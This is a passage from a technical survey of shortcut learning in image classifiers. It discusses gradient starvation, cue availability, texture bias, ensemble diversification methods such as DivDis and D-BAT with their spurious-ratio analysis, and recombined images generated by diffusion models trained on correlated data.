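The slope determines how strongly the image changes the weights. It is 0.5 when $\hat y = 0$, where the network favours neither class, and about 0.007 when $y\hat y = 5$. If colour alone has raised $y\hat y$ to 5 for every training image, each image contributes about 75 times less to learning shape than it did at the start. The network now learns shape very slowly, even though shape is as predictive as before.

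Pezeshki and colleagues define the strength $s_i$ of a feature from the training images and the untrained network, and write $z_j^*$ for how strongly the trained network responds to feature $j$. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if making $i$ stronger weakens the final response to $j$:

$$\frac{\mathrm{d}z_j^*}{\mathrm{d}(s_i^2)} < 0.$$

They prove that the stronger of two overlapping features does this to the weaker. The proof assumes a network so wide that its output stays approximately linear in its weights during training. It also assumes that each feature belongs mostly to its own training examples, with only slight overlap. In a diagonal set the cues overlap in every image, so applying the theorem there is an extrapolation.

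Their remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs, $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert \hat y\rVert^2$. This keeps $y\hat y$ from growing until the slope vanishes. They tested it by training a network to sort coloured handwritten digits into low and high. Colour matched the label on 80% to 90% of the training images but on only 10% of the test images. Ordinary training scored 23.7% on the test and spectral decoupling 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained in greyscale. On coloured images without a digit, the penalised network scored as badly as the ordinary one, which shows that it had still learned colour. But it was less confident about colour and had also learned the digits, so its predictions followed the digit when both were present.

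On CelebA, where blond men make up 0.85% of the training images for a hair-colour task, a variant of the penalty raised accuracy on the worst-classified group from 40% to 83%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. However, these results depend on more than the loss. For the digits, the team tuned the settings on the test images, which indirectly gave the procedure information that colour is the wrong cue. In both tasks, the cues are also only partially correlated. If they were completely correlated, the penalty might make a network learn several cues, but nothing in it would favour the intended one.

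### Predictive cues and available cues

Hermann et al. object that the strength of a feature, as defined for gradient starvation, mixes how predictive it is with how available it is. Their own experiments vary the two separately. They give each example two hidden values, one for a shortcut and one for the intended cue. Each value clusters around $+\mu$ in one class and $-\mu$ in the other, so its sign predicts the label with probability

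$$\rho = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(1 + \operatorname{erf}\big(\mu/\sqrt{2}\big)\Big).$$

They then multiply each value by an amplification $a$ before embedding it in the input. A larger $a$ makes the cue more available without making it more predictive. They compare each network with the statistically optimal classifier, which also gives some weight to the shortcut when the two cues are correlated.

The networks over-relied on the amplified shortcut, in some cases even when it was less predictive than the intended cue. Depth made this worse. Networks with linear hidden units were nearly unbiased, whereas units that introduce a non-linearity, such as ReLU, produced a clear bias. The theory behind these results uses the neural tangent kernel, a function that describes how a training step on one input changes the output for another in a very wide network. For two-layer ReLU networks, and with several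 approximations, Hermann et al. show that the output is more sensitive to the shortcut exactly when

$$a_s\,\mu_s > a_c\,\mu_c,$$

where $s$ stands for the shortcut and $c$ for the intended cue. A shortcut that is right 85% of the time has a $\mu$ of about 1.04, and a cue that is right 90% of the time has one of about 1.28. The shortcut would therefore win once its amplification is 1.24 times as large. The formula gives only the direction of the bias. The difference first appears in the ninth derivative of their sensitivity measure, which says little about its size in a real network.

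In images, size is a natural counterpart of amplification. Hermann et al. drew a circle and a square whose colours each predicted the label, and ResNet-18 relied more on the larger object even when it was less predictive. They also tested networks on Waterbirds, a collection of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and found that the networks relied on the background more than its predictive value warranted. Enlarging the birds, deleting patches of the background or removing its colour improved recognition of the birds.

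Size cannot be the only thing that makes a cue available, because networks can learn to rely on a single pixel. In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) changed one pixel in every CIFAR-10 training image, using the same position and colour for all images in a class. They chose pixels that would differ strongly and consistently from the originals. ResNet-18's accuracy on unaltered test images fell from 94.0% to 15.6%, and a compact vision transformer's fell from 87.5% to 18.2%. The altered data also gave a flatter loss surface, consistent with the DSprites plots. When ResNet-18 first reached 90% training accuracy, its weights had moved much less from their starting values than with clean data, which suggests that training stops at the nearest adequate solution. But closeness to the starting weights cannot fully explain the result, because a network already trained on clean images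 also learned to rely on the pixel when the team fine-tuned it on the altered ones.

An experimenter can separate availability from predictivity by setting $a$ and $\mu$ by hand, but this may not be possible in a trained network. More recently, *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured availability in such networks and found that it rises with the correlation between shortcut and label, so predictivity influences a quantity meant to be distinct from it. The measure also failed on Waterbirds for a shortcut that the network learned later than another one.

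### Where the accounts diverge

All of these accounts predict that colour beats orientation on DSprites, so that result cannot decide between them. Other experiments can.

If an experimenter shrinks the coloured objects without changing their colours, the rule from colour to label stays the same, so its Kolmogorov complexity should hardly change. Colour becomes less available, however, and the circle-and-square experiment indicates that reliance falls too. Description length alone therefore cannot explain which cue a model relies on. Parameter counts might capture some of the change, but Scimeca and colleagues measured them for only one rendering of each cue.

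Changing the loss can distinguish gradient starvation from the abundance argument. If networks settle on the easy cue because it uses up the gradient, a penalty on large outputs should allow them to learn the other cue as well. The abundance argument, which concerns how many networks fit the labels, gives no particular reason to expect this. The results on coloured digits favour gradient starvation, but only when colour is partially correlated with the label.

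Exceptions to the correlation are harder to interpret. Their loss stays high while the network relies on the shortcut, so starvation implies that they should keep pushing the network towards the intended cue. This fits the DiagViB-6 result, where making 5% of the examples exceptions nearly restored accuracy on shape. But in the experiment with the 95% accurate coordinate, about 5% of the examples also contradicted the simple feature, and the networks memorised them. This is also consistent with starvation, because memorising an example removes its gradient. It is harder to reconcile with the view that training finds the simplest function that fits all the data, since a single cut plus a long list of exceptions is presumably more complex than six cuts. It seems more likely that networks learn the simple cue first and fit the remaining examples afterwards.

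The accounts also differ on linear models. The starvation theorem requires only that the output be linear in the weights, as it is in any linear classifier, whereas Hermann et al. prove that linear networks have no bias towards available cues. The difference may come from the loss, since the starvation theorem depends on cross-entropy and Hermann et al. approximate training by kernel regression.

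### Texture bias revisited

Texture has long been the standard example of an easy cue in photographs, and Hermann et al. cite it as a case where availability may matter. The evidence came mainly from the cue-conflict benchmark, which recent work suggests favoured texture. Burgert and colleagues point out that its images spread the texture over the background as well as the object, and that the transferred texture carries colour and fragments of outline. The human participants, who mostly answered by shape, chose from buttons that showed silhouettes.

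*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) masks the texture in the background and keeps it inside the object. This raised shape-bias scores substantially across 86 networks. The networks had not changed, so their original scores partly reflected how much of each image the texture covered. Kim and colleagues found that convolutional networks choosing among all ImageNet classes identified the shape in 4% of the benchmark's images and the texture in 21%. On Kim and colleagues' own cleaner images, the figures were 46% for shape and 63% for texture, but they used different objects for the two cues, so these two figures can't be used to rank shape against texture.

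Training can also change which cue a network depends on. When Burgert and colleagues shuffled small pieces of the image, a ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62% of its accuracy, while one with ordinary training kept 28%, so the architecture alone does not determine the dependence on local shape. Some of the gain may come from alterations in modern recipes that resemble the shuffling. EfficientNet and MobileNetV3 kept only 24% and 22%, so newer training does not help every network.

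The data matter at least as much. Using ResNet-50 and the same basic training procedure, Burgert and colleagues found that networks relied most on shape in everyday photographs, depended more on colour in medical images, and were most sensitive to texture in aerial and satellite images. Their comparison cannot separate how predictive each cue was from how available it was, but it does show that simplicity alone does not make networks rely on a cue. On DSprites, colour needs a smaller network than any other cue, and it dominates. But the ordinary ResNet-50 kept 92% of its accuracy on greyscale photographs, and networks given only the colours of everyday photographs could classify almost nothing. Colour predicts too little about the objects in such photographs, whereas a diagonal set makes it a perfect predictor.

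## Training several models to disagree

An ensemble protects against a shortcut only if some of its members rely on another cue. Ordinary training does not encourage this, because each member's loss depends only on its own predictions and the labels. The members start from different random weights, but an easy cue tends to have a large basin of attraction, and a network that has learned it receives little gradient for learning the others. None of the 100 ordinarily trained CelebA networks favoured oval face over pale skin. If one run in a hundred learned to favour the harder cue, an ensemble would need 69 members for an even chance of including one.

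Diversification methods add a loss term that makes each member's training depend on the others. Every member still has to fit the labelled images, but the members also have to give different answers on a second, unlabelled collection called the disagreement set. In the cow and camel example, this set would include cows on sand. Two models that label every training photograph correctly but give different labels to a cow on sand can't both be relying on the ground. Choosing among the models after training requires labels or some other information.

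For models $f_1,\dots,f_M$ and a disagreement set $U$, the objective is

$$\sum_{i} \mathcal{L}_p(f_i) \;+\; \frac{\alpha}{M(M-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} A_U(f_i, f_j),$$

where $A_U$ measures how far two models agree on $U$, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the diversification objective. The main methods differ in their choice of $A_U$.

### Separating the gradients

In *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2021), Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues did without a disagreement set. They compared how two classifiers respond to small changes in the same training image. Let $h$ be the code that a shared encoder computes from an image, and let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the two classifiers' highest class scores. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, write the penalty as

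$$\delta = \nabla_h\, g_1 \cdot \nabla_h\, g_2 .$$

It is zero when the two gradients are perpendicular. If $h$ is the image itself, this happens when one classifier responds only to the left half and the other only to the right half.

The penalty therefore suits images in which each cue has its own region, such as a digit next to a photograph. But the colour and shape of a single object occupy the same pixels, and in that case perpendicular gradients are poor evidence that two classifiers use different cues. One could use the colour at the top of the object and the other the colour at the bottom, and their gradients would not overlap. An encoder that stores colour and shape separately would help, but if the encoder has discarded shape, no classifier that works from its output can use it.

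Results were mixed even when the cues occupied separate regions of the image. Pagliardini and colleagues trained pairs of classifiers on images that join two handwritten digits, one easy to classify and one harder. The classifiers either lost accuracy on the training task or barely learned the harder digit. However, the original work used up to 96 classifiers rather than two. Lee and colleagues tested 16 models on collages of four small pictures, each of which predicted the label. At 16 × 16 pixels, the best model for house numbers reached 86.3% accuracy on that cue. At 32 × 32 pixels, the best reached 49.6%, no better than guessing, and the models had learned only the handwritten digit.

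### DivDis: independent predictions

Lee and colleagues compare predictions instead of gradients. Their method, DivDis, uses one network with several heads, which are final layers with separate weights on top of the same shared layers. Each head learns the training labels, and the diversification objective makes the heads' predictions on $U$ statistically independent.

The measure of dependence is mutual information, which is zero when one head's answer says nothing about the other's. Let $P(a,b)$ be the share of images in $U$ on which head $i$ outputs class $a$ and head $j$ outputs class $b$, and let $P_i(a)$ and $P_j(b)$ be the shares for each head alone. Then

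$$I(f_i,f_j) = \sum_{a,b} P(a,b)\,\ln\frac{P(a,b)}{P_i(a)\,P_j(b)}.$$

This term alone has a trivial solution. A head that outputs the same class for every image in $U$ has zero mutual information with any other head. DivDis therefore adds a term for the frequencies of the predicted labels,

$$R(f_i) = \sum_a P_i(a)\,\ln\frac{P_i(a)}{\pi(a)},$$

where $\pi$ is the expected distribution of labels, usually the one in the training set. The full loss is

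$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}_p(f_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i\neq j} I(f_i,f_j) + \lambda_2 \sum_i R(f_i).$$

All heads train at the same time and share one backbone, so a training step takes about twice as much compute as an ordinary one. The increase comes mainly from processing a batch from $U$ as well as a labelled batch.

### D-BAT: opposite predictions

Pagliardini and colleagues call their method D-BAT, for diversity-by-disagreement training. It usually trains complete networks one after another. The first learns from the labels in the ordinary way, so it normally picks up the shortcut. The second learns the same labels but pays a penalty for each image in $U$ on which it agrees with the first. With two classes, if $p_i(y)$ is the probability that model $i$ gives to class $y$, the penalty for one image is

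$$A = -\ln\big(p_1(0)\,p_2(1) + p_1(1)\,p_2(0)\big).$$

The bracketed expression is the probability that the models would give different answers if each sampled its answer from its own probabilities. For more than two classes, D-BAT treats one model's predicted class as one outcome and groups all other classes as the second.

The idea comes from the theory of domain adaptation, which studies how models transfer from one data source to another. If at least one model that fits the training data is also right on the new images, the first model's error on those images can be no larger than its greatest disagreement with any model that fits the training data. The second network is trained to reach that greatest disagreement. Pagliardini and colleagues tried training both networks at once, but found that this tended to give more complicated solutions and could miss the simplest one, which may be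 the right one.

The D-BAT paper also proves a small theorem about colour and shape. The theorem assumes that colour and shape both always match the label in the training data, that the first model outputs the colour class, and that the unlabelled set $U$ contains only the two combinations missing from the training data, in equal numbers. Under these assumptions, the second model that minimises the D-BAT objective outputs the shape class.

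### Colour and shape on a two-by-two grid

In this example, one colour and one shape represent class 0, and the other colour and shape represent class 1. The diagonal set contains the two combinations in which colour and shape have the same class. The first classifier predicts the class from colour. The table compares four candidates for the second classifier on two disagreement sets. The balanced set contains all four combinations equally often, and the other contains only the two off-diagonal combinations. The table gives mutual information for definite predictions, and the average D-BAT penalty per image when both classifiers give their chosen class a probability of 0.9.

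| Second classifier | Fits the training labels | Mutual information, balanced | D-BAT, balanced | Mutual information, off-diagonal | D-BAT, off-diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour again | yes | 0.69 | 1.71 | 0.69 | 1.71 |
| Shape | yes | 0 | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| Opposite of colour | no | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| Class 1 only if both cues indicate it | yes | 0.22 | 1.34 | 0 | 0.96 |

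On the balanced set, a colour classifier and a shape classifier give each of the four possible pairs of answers on a quarter of the images. Every logarithm in the formula is then $\ln 1$, so the mutual information is 0. Two identical classifiers give only two of the pairs, each on half of the images, so their mutual information is $2 \times \tfrac12 \ln\frac{1/2}{1/4} = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$. It is the same for opposite classifiers, because one answer still determines the other. The D-BAT loss is $-\ln(0.9\times0.1+0.1\times0.9) = -\ln 0.18 \approx 1.71$ when the classifiers agree and $-\ln(0.9^2+0.1^2) = -\ln 0.82 \approx 0.20$ when they disagree.

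The mutual information penalty favours shape on the balanced set but not on the off-diagonal set, where shape and colour always give opposite answers, so the shape classifier scores no better than a second copy of the colour classifier. D-BAT works on the off-diagonal set, where shape is the only candidate that has the lowest penalty and also fits the labels, but it can fail on the balanced set. There, the opposite of colour has the lowest penalty, even though it gets every training label wrong. The training loss counteracts this, but at a confidence of 0.9 this classifier has a lower total loss than shape once $\alpha$ exceeds about 2.9.

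The grid also helps with the two teams' dispute over mutual information. Pagliardini and colleagues call it the wrong measure because it treats two models that always contradict each other as having no diversity. Lee and colleagues want that result, since a classifier and its exact opposite rely on the same cue. Each argument holds for one kind of disagreement set $U$. If $U$ contains only off-diagonal images, a model that uses colour and a model that uses shape should always contradict each other. If $U$ is balanced, constant contradiction indicates that both models use the same cue with its labels swapped.

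In practice, DivDis estimates mutual information from the heads' probabilities, not their predicted classes. Two identical heads with a confidence of 0.9 score 0.22 instead of 0.69, and a head that gives both classes a probability of 0.5 on every image in $U$ scores zero. A head can therefore lower the mutual information by becoming less certain on the disagreement set, without learning another cue.

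### What the first experiments found

Lee and colleagues made the correlation in Waterbirds complete by removing every training image of a bird on the unusual background. They used the original validation images, without labels, as the disagreement set. They then trained two heads with DivDis and used 16 labelled images to choose between them. DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy, the lowest among the four combinations of bird and background, of 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for an ensemble of two independent networks. Choosing between the two independent networks in the same way gave only 36.0%. The labels alone therefore did not produce the gain, because neither independent network had learned to rely enough on the bird.

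On a CelebA task where the intended label, an open mouth, was completely correlated with lipstick, DivDis raised worst-group accuracy from 57.0% with ordinary training to 85.6%. The improvement on chest X-rays was much smaller. AUC rose from 0.717 to 0.737 for collapsed lungs without a drain and barely changed for those with one. Although the heads did not use drain labels, Lee and colleagues needed them to sample a disagreement set in which half the images showed a drain.

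Pagliardini and colleagues tested D-BAT with two kinds of disagreement set, one from the same source as the test images and one from elsewhere. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for a single model, chosen from two by validation accuracy.

| Task | Ordinary, first setting | D-BAT, images like the test set | Ordinary, second setting | D-BAT, other images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 12.3 | 90.2 | 27.1 | 90.1 |
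| Digit joined to clothing | 52.9 | 94.8 | 52.9 | 89.0 |
| Digit joined to car or truck | 50.0 | 73.3 | 50.0 | 58.0 |
| Waterbirds, original version | 86.0 | 88.7 | – | – |
| Office-Home | 50.4 | 51.1 | 51.7 | 51.7 |
| Camelyon17 | 80.3 | 93.1 | 80.3 | 88.8 |

In the first three tasks, the shortcut is completely correlated with the label. In the second setting, D-BAT still worked on the coloured digits task even though the disagreement images showed digits that were in neither the training nor the test set. But in the last of the joined tasks, accuracy was only eight points above guessing when the disagreement set paired the digits with frogs, cats and other things that were neither cars nor trucks. In all three tasks, the validation images had random shortcuts, so choosing the better model relied on labelled images in which the shortcut did not correlate with the label.

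The gains on natural images are harder to interpret because nobody labelled the cues in them, so higher accuracy does not show that the models relied on different cues. Accuracy hardly improved on Office-Home, which contains pictures of 65 kinds of everyday object in four styles. On Camelyon17, where the task is to detect tumours in tissue images from a hospital that is not in the training set, D-BAT raised accuracy considerably, and DivDis reached 90.4% in a separate experiment. Unlabelled images can also help without a diversification objective. NoisyStudent, which trains a network on its own predicted labels for such images, reached 86.7% on Camelyon17.

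A network can also satisfy the objective without learning a new cue. Suppose the training images are sharp and the disagreement images in $U$ are blurred. The second network could follow colour on sharp images and reverse its answer on blurred ones. It would then fit every training label and contradict the first network everywhere on $U$. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that D-BAT fails when telling the two sets of images apart is easier than learning another cue. They needed values of $\alpha$ from 1 down to one millionth, partly because larger networks find such solutions more easily.

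### The spurious ratio

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, measured how much these results depend on the disagreement set. They describe a set by its spurious ratio, the share of images on which the shortcut and the intended cue give the same label. If $h$ is the rule that follows the shortcut and $h^*$ the rule that follows the intended cue,

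$$r_U = P_{x\sim U}\big(h(x) = h^*(x)\big).$$

The ratio is 1 under complete correlation. In the two-by-two example, it is 0.5 for the balanced set and 0 for the off-diagonal set.

Their theoretical case extends the grid to points in a square. The sign of the horizontal coordinate is the intended cue, and the sign of the vertical coordinate is the shortcut. The training points come from two opposite quarters of the square, where both cues give the same label. Each classifier is a straight line through the centre. The first classifier follows the shortcut, and the aim is to determine which line each method finds next. For comparison with D-BAT, Benoit and colleagues use a version of DivDis that trains its models one after another.

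At a ratio of 0, D-BAT finds the intended vertical line, whereas DivDis finds a line tilted by 45 degrees. At 0.5, DivDis finds the vertical line, whereas D-BAT finds the shortcut with its labels swapped. Between the two, the DivDis line is tilted away from the vertical by

$$\arctan\frac{1-2r}{1-r}.$$

The line tilts because DivDis requires the second classifier to agree with the first on exactly half of $U$. The two already agree on a share $r$ of the images, since both fit the labels there. To reach half, the second classifier must also give the shortcut's answer on a further share $0.5-r$, drawn from images on which the cues conflict. At $r=0.25$ the line is tilted by about 34 degrees and mislabels a third of the conflicting images, and at $r=0$ it mislabels half of them.

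The proof for D-BAT assumes completely confident classifiers. Under that assumption, a single agreement incurs an infinite penalty, so in theory the method should jump to the swapped shortcut as soon as the ratio exceeds 0. In the team's experiments, which used ordinary probabilities and a finite sample of points, the line turned gradually.

The same pattern appeared on images that join a zero or a one to a car or a truck. Benoit and colleagues trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on data where digit and vehicle were completely correlated, and changed only how they paired the two halves in the disagreement set. D-BAT did best at a ratio of 0 and DivDis at 0.5, and accuracy was up to 30 percentage points lower at other ratios. Neither changing $\alpha$ nor training more models compensated for a poorly matched ratio. As the ratio approached 1, both methods fell to chance accuracy,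 because at a ratio of 1 no image in $U$ separates the cues.

This partly explains the earlier successes. The Waterbirds validation images show each kind of bird equally often on each background, so the two cues agree on half of the images, the ratio that suits DivDis. The ratio also depends on the number of classes. If two cues vary independently over $L$ equally common classes, they agree on $1/L$ of the images. In ten-class coloured digits with random colours, the ratio is 0.1, which is close to the best value for D-BAT even though the colours are not deliberately chosen to conflict with the digits. The optimum of 0.5 for DivDis comes from two-class tasks, and the value that corresponds to independence would presumably be lower with more classes.

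Benoit and colleagues suggest mixing the two losses according to an estimate of the ratio, or collecting images with a chosen ratio. Both are difficult when the shortcut is unknown, because computing the ratio requires the labels that both rules assign to the images in $U$. A developer who can compute the ratio exactly already has labels for the intended cue and could train on them directly.

### Many ways to disagree

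Even a disagreement set with the right ratio does not guarantee that any model learns the intended cue. In the two-by-two example, one classifier could follow colour, a second could output class 1 only if both cues indicate it, and a third could output class 1 if either does. All three fit the diagonal set. Any two of them agree on at most one of the two off-diagonal combinations, so they count as diverse. But if shape is the intended cue, each is right on at most one of these combinations.

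Benoit and colleagues prove the general statement for two classes. For $n$ images there can be $2n-1$ labellings such that any two agree on at most half of the images, and none is more than 50% accurate. A network flexible enough to produce any labelling could therefore have thousands of diverse but useless versions. In practice two models are often enough because training does not pick labellings at random. The second model usually learns the easiest remaining labelling that meets the objective, so the method works if the intended cue is the next easiest for the network to learn.

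That order depends on architecture and pretraining. Benoit and colleagues compared a range of pretrained networks on Office-Home and on Waterbirds with complete correlation. The second-best network was 10 to 20 percentage points behind the best, and no network was the best on both datasets. ImageNet accuracy predicted performance poorly. A vision transformer with the highest ImageNet accuracy of the group did much worse than the best network in all cases, and another that ranked third on ImageNet failed completely with DivDis.

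Adding more models did not close the gap. With the second-best network on Waterbirds, D-BAT had a worst-group accuracy of 57.1% with either two or five models. DivDis scored 49.4% with two heads and 48.4% with five, a difference well within the variation between runs. These figures are for the best model in each ensemble, which the researchers selected with the test labels, so selection without those labels could only do as well or worse. The identical D-BAT figures mean that the third, fourth and fifth models did not beat the best of the first two.

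This result may not carry over to tasks with more than two cues. In the collages of Lee and colleagues, where four pictures each predict the label, four heads did better than two. The best accuracy rose from 66.5% to 75.1% for house numbers and from 62.5% to 66.1% for clothing, but only from 51.5% to 53.4% for the photographs, which are the hardest. WCST-ML on DSprites also has four cues, so two models could not cover them all. But Benoit and colleagues found that DivDis got worse as the number of heads grew towards 64.

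The best network also depends on the disagreement set. To show this, Benoit and colleagues divided the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five and used the group as the intended label. They also divided the images in two other ways, one easy for a fully connected network to learn and the other easy for ResNet-18. The training set contained only images on which all three divisions agreed, so each network had its own shortcut. In each of two disagreement sets, one shortcut always contradicted the intended label and the other matched it half of the time.

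| Shortcut that always contradicts the label | Fully connected network | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| The fully connected network's | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| ResNet-18's | 55.4% | 77.0% |

The table gives test accuracy with D-BAT, the only method the team used in this experiment. Each network does well when its own shortcut has a spurious ratio of 0 and has accuracy close to chance when the ratio is 0.5. The same disagreement set can have different ratios for different networks because they start with different shortcuts. The team designed these shortcuts to produce the effect, so the size of the difference is not typical of natural data.

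### Disagreeing on the training images

A separate disagreement set is hard to find for a collection as broad as ImageNet. Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, replace it with hard images from the training set. They keep the D-BAT penalty but multiply it for each training image $n$ by a weight

$$\alpha_n = \frac{\ell_n}{\bar\ell^{\,2}},$$

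where $\ell_n$ is the ensemble's loss on the image and $\bar\ell$ is the average loss over the current batch. Images with a high loss get more weight. The average weight in a batch is $1/\bar\ell$, so it is small early in training, when nearly every image is still hard. It rises from 0.5 to 2 as the average loss falls from 2 to 0.5.

The method also applies the penalty to one random pair of models per batch instead of to all pairs, so the computation it requires does not grow with the square of the number of models. In the main experiments, the team trained only the last two layers of a large pretrained vision transformer for each member of the ensemble. On ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions of ImageNet objects, a single ordinary model was 44.7% accurate, while averaging the predictions of 5 models gave 48.7% and averaging those of 50 gave 53.8%.

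Averaging may improve accuracy even if no member has learned the intended cue. When Rubinstein and colleagues picked the best single model for each test set instead of averaging, ordinary ensembles of five models trained with different settings did better than the dedicated diversification methods. Highly diverse models can also be inaccurate. In one setting, the five models gave five different answers to practically every image, but their accuracy on the ordinary ImageNet test was 1.0%. The team had selected that setting for detecting corrupted images, not for classifying them.

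Hard training images can replace a disagreement set only if some of them break the correlation. A few images in natural collections probably do, but no image in a diagonal set does. When models disagree on a diagonal image, at least one of them has the label wrong, so their disagreement is not evidence that they use different cues.

Altering the training images is another option. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) applies a disagreement term to blurred inputs, for ensembles that detect satellite images unlike their training data. With everything else equal, the term raised the AUC for this task by 0.5 to 2.0 percentage points. The experiment did not test for shortcuts, and blurring an image of a cow on grass would not produce the missing image of a cow on sand.

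## New cue combinations from diffusion models trained on correlated images

A diffusion model trained on cows on grass and camels on sand can supply the missing evidence only if it also generates cows on sand. Scimeca and colleagues report that models trained only on diagonal images do generate recombined images, which show cue combinations absent from the training data. A diffusion model that did its training task perfectly would never produce such images, so this result needs an explanation.

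### How a diffusion model makes an image

Training consists of spoiling images with noise and teaching a network to restore them. Write a clean image as a list of pixel values $x_0$. At noise level $t$, between 0 and 1, the noisy image is

$$x_t = \alpha_t\, x_0 + \sigma_t\, \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a list of independent random numbers from the standard normal distribution. The factors $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ set the proportions of image and noise. In a cosine schedule, $\alpha_t = \cos(\pi t/2)$ and $\sigma_t = \sin(\pi t/2)$, so $x_t$ is the clean image at $t=0$ and pure noise at $t=1$.

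The network, called the denoiser, receives $x_t$ and outputs an estimate $\hat x_\theta(x_t)$ of the clean image. In *Shortcut Bias Mitigation via Ensemble Diversity Using Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper that added CelebA to the WCST-ML tests, the loss for one image is

$$L_\theta = \frac{1+\alpha_t^2}{\sigma_t^2}\,\big\lVert x_0 - \hat x_\theta(x_t)\big\rVert^2 .$$

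The fraction is probably a misprint for $1+\alpha_t^2/\sigma_t^2$, the weight in the earlier method that the paper follows, but the two differ by a factor of at most 2. Either way, errors on nearly clean images count most. Each training step draws images, noise levels and noise at random and adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower the loss, without using the class labels.

The squared error is lowest when the output is the average of all clean images that could have led to $x_t$, each weighted by its probability. For a very noisy input this average is a blur, and for a nearly clean input it is a sharp image. The estimate also gives the score, the direction in which a small change makes the noisy image more probable:

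$$\nabla \log p_t(x_t) = \frac{\alpha_t\, \hat x_\theta(x_t) - x_t}{\sigma_t^2}.$$

To generate a new image, the program starts from pure noise and lowers the noise level in steps. Scimeca and colleagues use a sampling rule called DDIM (denoising diffusion implicit models). At level $t$ it estimates the clean image, works out which noise would account for the rest, and recombines the two at a lower level $s$:

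$$\hat\epsilon = \frac{x_t - \alpha_t\,\hat x_\theta(x_t)}{\sigma_t}, \qquad x_s = \alpha_s\,\hat x_\theta(x_t) + \sigma_s\,\hat\epsilon .$$

These steps repeat until $s=0$. DDIM adds no new noise, so the starting noise determines the finished image. The models are also unconditional, so a user cannot request a green square and can only keep sampling until one appears.

### Why a perfect denoiser would not recombine cues

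Consider an "image" of only two numbers, one for colour and one for shape, each either $+1$ or $-1$. The diagonal set contains $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ in equal numbers. The denoiser with the lowest loss is then

$$\hat x^*(x_t) = \tanh\!\left(\frac{\alpha_t\,(x_{t,1}+x_{t,2})}{\sigma_t^2}\right)\cdot(1,1).$$

Its two outputs are always equal, so every sample ends on the diagonal. Compare a denoiser that estimates each number from its own noisy value alone:

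$$\hat x_k(x_t) = \tanh\!\left(\frac{\alpha_t\, x_{t,k}}{\sigma_t^2}\right), \qquad k = 1,2.$$

Here each number takes the sign of its own starting noise, and half of the samples are off-diagonal. But this denoiser has a higher loss than the perfect denoiser, which uses the noisy colour as evidence about the shape and the noisy shape as evidence about the colour. When image and noise have equal weight, the mean squared error is about 0.45 per number, compared with 0.23 for the perfect denoiser. Training therefore pushes the network towards the correlation.

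Even with unlimited diagonal training images, the perfect denoiser would generate new images, but only diagonal ones. With a finite training set, its output would be an average over the training images alone, so sampling would reproduce them exactly. Recombined images are therefore errors under the training loss, and the explanation for them must lie in the kinds of error that real networks make.

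### Burn-in, originative and exact

Scimeca and colleagues trained one diffusion model on each diagonal set. The denoiser is a U-Net with about 9 million parameters. A U-Net shrinks the image in stages and then enlarges it, passing details directly from the first half of the network to the second. They trained for up to 1,200 epochs and generated about 100,000 images from models saved at different points in training, without removing bad images.

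Some samples show combinations absent from the training images, including green hearts, white hearts, green squares and female children. To count them, the team trained a near-perfect classifier, or oracle, on the full coloured DSprites grid to recognise the class of every cue. They recorded the share of generated images that the oracle placed in off-diagonal cells, and distinguished three stages of training.

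During burn-in, a high share of the images combine cues in new ways, but the images are poor. In the originative stage, the images look like the training data, and some still combine cues in new ways, though fewer than during burn-in. In the exact stage, the images are nearly perfect and new combinations become much rarer, as expected from the argument about the perfect denoiser.

The originative stage falls at very different epochs in the three collections. The last column multiplies epochs by training images.

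| Collection | Training images | Originative stage, epochs | Images processed, millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured DSprites | 34,998 | 10–100 | 0.35–3.5 |
| UTKFace | 1,634 | 450–800 | 0.7–1.3 |
| CelebA | 2,914 | 1,000–1,200 | 2.9–3.5 |

By this count, the intervals for both face collections fall within the DSprites interval. The much longer training on faces may therefore be due mainly to the small size of those collections. But the network is also trained on each face hundreds of times, which gives it more opportunity to memorise individual photographs.

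Only DSprites has an oracle count. For the faces, the team inferred the interval from the behavior of ensembles trained to disagree on the generated images, a less direct measure of recombination.

### What the oracle can count

The oracle has to assign every image, however malformed, to one of the 81 DSprites cells, all but 3 of which are off-diagonal. If it assigned unrecognisable blobs to cells at random, 96% of them would count as off-diagonal. A high off-diagonal share during burn-in is therefore about what one would expect from a model that has learned nothing about the cues. This share may then fall largely because the images become recognisable.

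The oracle's errors also matter when the images look good. Suppose a model generates only diagonal images, all slightly blurred, and the oracle, trained on clean drawings, misclassifies each of the four cues in 5% of them. If the errors are independent, the oracle will place $1-0.95^4$, or about 19%, of the images off the diagonal. With an error rate of 1% per cue, it would still place about 4% there. An oracle that is near-perfect on real DSprites images may well make more errors on generated ones.

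Rejecting malformed images first, then measuring the oracle's errors on diagonal images with similar defects, would make the count more convincing. Listing the new combinations by pairs of cues would also help, because a slightly shrunken object might change size class without any real recombination, whereas a green square is hard to mistake for one from a diagonal set in which squares have another colour.

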